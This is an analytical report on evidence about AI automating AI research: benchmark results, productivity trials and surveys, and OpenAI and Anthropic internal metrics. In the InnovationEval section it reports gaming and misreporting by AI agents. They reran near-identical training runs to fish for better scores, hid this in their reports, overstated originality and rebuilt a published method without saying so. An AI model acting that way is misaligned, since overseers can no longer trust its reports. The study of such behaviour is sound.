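### Improving a fixed score

Several early tests of research skill are now mainly of historical interest. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave agents and human experts seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. Agents scored higher when each side had two hours, but the experts scored higher when each had 32, because they made better use of the extra time. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from the same year, used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the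 maximum fifteen months later.

Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

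The possible gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers have already optimized the code for large training runs, so the figure of 52 does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The comparison with earlier models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. The human comparison covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how far people could get with more time.

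The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the least time, gives some idea of what people can do over a longer period. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The contest used different code from Anthropic's test, so the figures of 31 and 52 are not directly comparable. But people kept finding improvements long after the first eight hours.

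The contest also shows that trying to improve a score can produce ideas that are useful elsewhere. One early record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An agent that only optimizes a score could therefore contribute real innovations if people choose the right score.

### Solving a set problem

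In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which agents had to invent their own methods. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety that matters because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate that situation by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong.

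The weak model's own score is the floor. The score that the strong model reaches after training on correct answers is the ceiling. A method's success is the share of the gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (score achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. The project took 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

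Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result therefore shows that a company could buy a better answer to this problem for less than many researchers earn in a month, but not that one agent is better than one researcher.

The conditions were favourable, however, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This difficulty is central to the dispute over compute, since agents may produce candidates much faster than a company can test them at full scale. METR (2026) also points out that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, so it is hard to judge from published examples how common such results are.

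Another Anthropic project suggests that this one was not a fluke. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. "Well-characterized" means that people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the result does not show that agents can decide which failures matter or work out how to detect one that nobody has described yet.

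### Open-ended research

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents less to start from. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether an agent could invent a new post-training technique (a way of training a model further after its main training run) that beat a strong existing method. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

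They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper. The agents had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. That much computing costs thousands of dollars.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from existing methods Sol already knew.

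Both agents also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above a typical run. The agents' working notes show that both understood this. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its final report mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were in their reports. A manager who trusted these reports might have put useless methods forward for larger and more expensive tests.

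Owen and Bye then checked whether the agents had failed only because they lacked a good idea. By then, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of them matched the original score. This is evidence against a division of labour in which people have the ideas and AI carries them out, because the agents struggled to carry out an idea they already had.

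The test uses only one paper, so the results could be quite different for another technique. A published method is also a hard standard to meet, because researchers publish the ideas that worked and abandon many others. A typical human team with the same 3,000 hours might fail too. The 15% can't be compared directly with the 97% from Anthropic's test, which measures how close the agents came to a model trained on correct answers rather than to a method that people invented.

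METR's November update also included open-ended work. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, a task its own staff do, and the staff scored the designs. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. Most of that work is studying AI rather than building it, but it requires similar planning and interpretation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

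*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models against the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean the job is 65% automated, because some requirements are much easier than others and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

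In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported this as a major finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw so many blank answers would first suspect a flaw in the experiment.

Epoch AI has already dropped one task from the test. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so the organization now partly automates that step. This suggests that a model's average score can understate its practical effect, since a company can automate each task as soon as AI does it well enough.

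In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round of tests with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar scores on a general index of ability can therefore differ widely in how well they do this kind of work. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have AI review AI.

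### Judging what to do next

Other tests measure only how well models choose what to do, without having them carry it out. Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

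These figures overstate the models' ability because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was good, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates held everywhere, a model that wins 64% of the first set would win half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly about two-thirds of the time. The judge also never saw what would have happened if someone had followed the model's advice. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since every model was tested on the same moments.

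*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposed AI safety projects. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and one scored below that.

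With 92 pairs, random guessing gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and the apparent decline in November may be noise. But 60% is clearly below 77%, and the rerun gives no sign that newer models are catching up. METR's staff also found that models did worse than people at another form of judgment, scoring philosophical arguments.

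Anthropic's result may differ from that of *TASTE* because the decisions tested differ in size. The next step in a debugging session often succeeds or fails within minutes, and a model can learn from many similar cases. A research proposal may take months to succeed or fail, and even then experts disagree about which proposals are good.

### Why a cheap and reliable score matters

With a reliable score, an agent can succeed by testing many ideas, even if it can't tell in advance which will work. Suppose only 5% of its ideas work. If it can test 50 of them, the chance that at least one works is 92%, and the score shows which one. If it has no score and chooses an idea at random, the chance that its choice works is still 5%, however many ideas it has. Picking the better of two ideas 60% of the time, as the best model in *TASTE* does, raises that to about 6%. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses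 a score in this way, generating many versions of a program and keeping those that score best.

InnovationEval shows that giving agents a score to improve is not enough. Each measurement needed a training run and contained a lot of random variation, so the agents could make relatively few attempts and could easily mistake luck for progress, or pass it off as progress. Epoch AI also wanted a new technique, but rerunning an old one could raise the score. Making code run faster has neither problem, because a test takes minutes and the time saved is what the developer wants.

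Training widens the gap between abilities that are easy to check and those that are harder to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This works best when a computer can mark the answers, so developers have used it mostly for mathematics and programming. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three, which mostly cover those two fields. It warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

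People also do some of the research before a scored test begins. The people who set up the weak-to-strong experiment had already decided that the problem was important, made it measurable and defined success. In Epoch AI's list of research phases, those steps cover most of "decide" and part of "design".

Anthropic's argument that each person could direct far more work therefore depends on how many research problems people can turn into scored tasks. The argument seems sound for everyday efficiency improvements, where the goal is usually a lower cost or a higher score on an agreed test. It is less convincing for problems such as whether a model is trustworthy, where agents that optimize a flawed measure could make the model look better without making it safer.

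### From test results to a company's pace

Even perfect test results would not show how fast a frontier developer is moving, partly because the tests are too small. In InnovationEval, each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing larger tests, including one that needs 20,864 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each run. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish that run in about an hour. No public test comes close in scale to the experiments that a developer runs before it changes its main training run, which are the experiments where mistakes do the most damage.

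Agents inside a company may run on a model that outsiders can't test yet, and they can search the company's code and records of past experiments, which should make them more useful than public tests suggest. But the company's problems are messier than test tasks, with unclear goals and results that nobody can check automatically, which should make the agents less useful. Test scores don't show which effect is larger.

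Evaluators also tend to choose tasks just beyond the reach of current models. METR says that it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This makes progress visible, but it also means that the tests focus on work that is about to become automatable. Scores can rise quickly while other parts of research hardly change. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. That estimate depends on progress carrying over to those other parts, and the results on open-ended tasks are a reason to doubt that it will.

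Better tests are possible but slow and expensive to make. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon today would pass 100 hours in about seven months, so the new tasks could be too easy soon after they were ready.

Finally, these tests measure what AI does alone, but most researchers at frontier developers work with it. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements could save an experienced researcher several hours. It could also slow the researcher down if they have to search a confidently worded report for a mistake like Astra's. Experimenters have to measure people working with and without AI to find out which happens more often.

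## Experiments and surveys on researchers who use AI

The most direct way to test whether AI speeds up skilled people is to randomize when they may use it. METR ran such an experiment in early 2025, with software developers instead of AI researchers. Models have improved so much since then that its main result applies to an older generation of tools. The trial still matters because METR also asked the developers how much they thought AI had helped, and most later evidence consists of people's answers to that question.

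### A randomized trial in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define the tasks first and then measuring time:

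change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They did not have to use it if they thought it would not help.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts overestimated the saving even more, with 34 economists predicting 39% on average and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

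The developers estimated reasonably well in general and were wrong only about AI's effect. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones about equally well with and without AI.

Screen recordings suggest that the developers were slower with AI because they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results, though they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues also list over-optimism as a likely cause, since people who expect a tool to help will keep using it when it doesn't.

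It is unclear how far this applies to frontier developers, even for 2025. Their engineers also maintain large codebases that they know well. But much research code is new and short-lived, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI substantially speeding up small new projects.

### Why the repeat gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they considered the data unreliable.

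The raw results suggest a modest speedup. METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

The more serious problem was selection, both in who took part and in which tasks they submitted. Coding agents had become common during 2025, and a growing share of developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

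Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of those hours and 80% on the other 40, or 38% overall. If the developer withholds the second group of tasks from the study, METR measures a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI. The refusals are therefore an imperfect sign of how useful developers found AI. They are even weaker evidence that AI made developers faster, because developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them while it slowed them down.

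Finally, agents made it hard to measure how much time a developer spends on a task. A developer can give one agent a task, start another agent on a second task and write an email while both run. The time until the first task is finished overstates the time the developer spent on it, and the time spent typing instructions leaves out checking the agents' work and switching between tasks.

METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to comply. Another option is to assign each person to do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it. That would stop people from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

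Evidence from records of work with agents is easier to collect. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff spent. They cover only tasks that the staff gave to an agent, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI saved across all their work.

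### What researchers report

As experiments have run into difficulties, surveys have become the main source of evidence on labour uplift. METR ran one of the most detailed between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

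The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI.

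Anthropic's figures are higher. In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's definitions or their own biases. It still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

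An earlier Anthropic survey, with fewer than 20 respondents, had a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a commentary quoted by wunan. In a group that small, a few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median, so the main result can depend on which average is reported.

The highest figure, the uplift of about 12 that Cotra cites, comes from informal remarks rather than a survey with a fixed question, so the rise from 4 to 12 is not a measured trend. METR saw better evidence in its autumn investigation of Anthropic, which drew on employee surveys and about 15 staff interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

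### Speed, value and work nobody would have done

An uplift of 4 is hard to interpret. Under the literal reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who each got four hours of work done in every hour. That is a very strong claim, and a respondent who has watched an agent finish a day's coding in two hours may have meant something much weaker.

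Much of the difference comes from the tasks people have in mind. METR gives the example of academics who use AI to build small websites for their projects. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, which AI does not speed up, and 4 hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times. But without AI, the researcher would not have built the website and would have spent those 4 hours on other work. If the website is only slightly more useful than that other work, the gain in value is close to zero.

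Frontier developers have similar cases. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so the benefit is whatever the company gains from having fewer errors, rather than four years of saved labour.

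Anthropic tried to exclude such work from its March poll by asking about projects people would have been doing anyway. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of everything they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) inferred from the amount of code written at Anthropic that uplift is plausibly above 2, but this estimate has the same weakness. METR notes that AI might speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than 20 times, while that code is only 5–20% as valuable as the code people wrote before. Researchers might also write some code just because they enjoy making things with AI.

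Measuring speed can also understate the benefit. If AI lets a researcher run an analysis they couldn't do before, the gain may be far larger than the hours saved. METR prefers to measure value because it is closer to what each person contributes to AI progress, but acknowledges that people find it harder to estimate. Even a perfect measure of value would capture labour uplift rather than acceleration. According to METR, Anthropic put the overall uplift to its research and development at "well short of" 2 in its document on Mythos Preview, which is compatible with a much larger uplift for individual researchers.

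### How much people overestimate

Becker and colleagues' first trial is the only study METR knows of that compares people's beliefs about AI's effect with a measurement of the same work. The developers thought that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but their time had actually risen to 119%. They therefore overstated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figures of 4 and 12 by that factor would give about 2.7 and 8.

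This is only a rough guide. The error could be smaller now that the gains are larger and easier to notice, or larger because people run several agents at once and choose different tasks. But an error of the size METR found would not explain away a fourfold uplift. For that, researchers would have to be misjudging their work much more badly than the developers in METR's study did, or answering a different question.

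METR's survey gives some reason to think that the largest self-reported gains might be exaggerated. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It was confident that two were exaggerating, based on their public results, and it doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two had given too little information to judge. The sample is small, but these are the only claims of this size that anyone has checked in public, and METR confirmed none of them as a tenfold gain in value.

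METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group. METR tentatively believes they corrected for a bias they knew about from the trial, but they may have overcorrected.

Reported changes over time are not much more reliable than the reported levels. The respondents' estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 refers to the period when the trial measured a slowdown, although the trial involved different people and work. If people overstate by the same factor every year, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is real, though both figures are too high. But respondents gave both answers in 2026, and someone impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time.

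METR advises companies to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. These people are used to deciding what AI tools are worth, and they do not have to judge their own work.

### A survey as evidence of safety

Surveys have also served as evidence that a model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

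METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the answer options first. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen that answer, it could not have shown that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording also encouraged respondents to understate the model's capabilities. The introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

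Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that Anthropic strongly pressured them, but following up only on the worrying answers can only reduce the number of such answers. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

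METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a field of research after months of public use. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can show what researchers expect and why, though they cannot measure uplift. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and nine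 were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A random sample would probably have been less worried, since many of the participants had already published on the subject or had been recommended as people who had thought about it.

The main split was between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier developers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Both optimists and sceptics tended to think AI would be worse at coming up with research ideas than at carrying them out. Two participants thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is consistent with the later test results on research judgment.

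Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics said their field rewards scepticism, and one said that raising the subject could make someone look like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. These explanations may all be partly true, but they don't settle who is right. Events since then have favoured the company researchers on one point. One of them suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, then perhaps five doublings away, and public models are now less than one doubling short of it.

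According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models, half expected them to stay internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the participants' positions, and the boundary between "internal" and "mixed" is a matter of judgment.

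The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company would speed up its competitors by selling its best research system. In ten interviews, participants pointed to scarce compute, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the compute than by selling it. Participants in six interviews raised security concerns, including the risk that competitors would train their own models on a released model's answers.

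By contrast, participants in ten interviews said that companies need revenue and investment too badly to withhold their best products. One startup founder thought researchers focused on superintelligence overlook this pressure. A researcher at a frontier developer added that AI companies know little about most other industries, so they would gain more by selling to experts in those fields than by trying to automate everything themselves.

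Some participants expected a compromise in which a company keeps its strongest model for its own research and sells cheaper models trained on that model's output. Customers and outside evaluators would then see only the weaker models, and the company's own records would be the main evidence of what the strongest one could do.

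## What the companies' own records show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of their own records. They cover real research on the companies' own systems, which no public test does. But each company decided what to count, and most of the figures measure how much work the AI agents do, which is easier to measure than how much the next model improves.

### How long OpenAI's agents run

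OpenAI compares its agents' work with its staff's in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for twelve hours uses six agent-workdays. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes the company's November report. That was eleven times an earlier level, which must have been about half an agent-workday. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the number of agents running at once reached a daily peak of four or more on average.

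Running time doesn't measure results. An agent that spends all night repeating a failed repair uses as many agent-workdays as one that spends the night finding and fixing the fault. Use also varies widely around the average. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use used roughly ten times as much AI, measured at list prices, as the median researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

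OpenAI sorted the tokens the agents produced (the word fragments that models read and write) into Epoch AI's six research phases. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Counting tokens understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. Still, the pattern is consistent with the tests in which agents were better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

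Some of OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is that its researchers ask other people for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. Researchers apparently now take these problems to agents. This frees time for the people who used to answer them, but troubleshooting is only one kind of work.

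In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025, even though new safety restrictions had cut some training that summer. This is harder to interpret because OpenAI's compute also grew significantly. If a company doubles its chips and each researcher runs twice as many experiments, the chips alone could explain the increase. Experiments per unit of compute would be a better measure, but even that would rise if researchers switched to smaller experiments.

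### Which tasks the agents finish

In its November report, OpenAI measures quality mainly by how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI.

An automated classifier produces estimates of this kind. In the method that OpenAI described in September, an AI agent searches each session for evidence of how the task turned out and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 30 of 100 sessions were unclear and 35 of the other 70 succeeded, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. If agents tend to fail on the tasks that are hardest to check, the true rate would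 be near the bottom of that range.

Success also varies greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed on 75% of complex tasks in coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A likely reason is that a training run produces a steady stream of numbers that an agent can compare with what it expects, whereas inference code has to be both correct and fast on many chips at once.

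This spread makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and agents did not improve at either. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47%. In OpenAI's own data, monitoring was among the categories that grew most between January and August, so part of the doubling may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over.

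OpenAI says that researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks more often. These harder assignments would bias the results in the other direction by hiding some of the agents' improvement. The company could separate the agents' improvement from the change in assignments by reporting success on a fixed mix of tasks.

In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that fails on its own may therefore need only one correction to succeed, so agents' work on the 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks they did not finish unaided was not necessarily wasted.

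How much time a 46% success rate saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and redoes every failure from the beginning, the successes save about 14 hours. After checking, the researcher still gains about nine hours if each result takes half an hour to check, but loses about an hour if each takes an hour and a half.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If that answer is taken literally, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so each person's work is about 1.7 times as valuable. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked technical workers about value, and far below the speedups people report. However, the trade was hypothetical, and respondents did not actually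 have to give up any colleagues.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

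### How much code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's best-known figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A headline on the technology news site The Decoder put the share at over 90%, but the article was about the same Anthropic essay, so the higher figure is not evidence that the share rose after May.

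The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude's share of that code is therefore probably well above 80%. If engineers still wrote a fifth of it themselves, they would be writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024, which seems unlikely when agents write most of the code. If engineers write no more code themselves than they did in 2024, Claude's share is at least 87.5%.

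Neither number directly measures productivity. Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines written, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count.

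Quality is harder to establish. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude also reviews every proposed change to the codebase. When Anthropic applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This shows that the review is useful, but estimating how much time it saves engineers would also require the number of false alarms. People still review code too, and The Decoder reports that their review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

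Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds on tasks of different difficulty. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days it would normally take.

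A copy of Claude counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. If a user notices a mistake the next day and fixes it by hand, the session contains no correction, so Claude could count a failure as a success. Epoch AI also found that models prefer their own work to better work by people, so Claude may judge its own work too generously. The 50-point rise is too large for a small bias to explain, but Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the success rates in the short term.

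Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its own judge. The difference is therefore not evidence that Claude is the better researcher.

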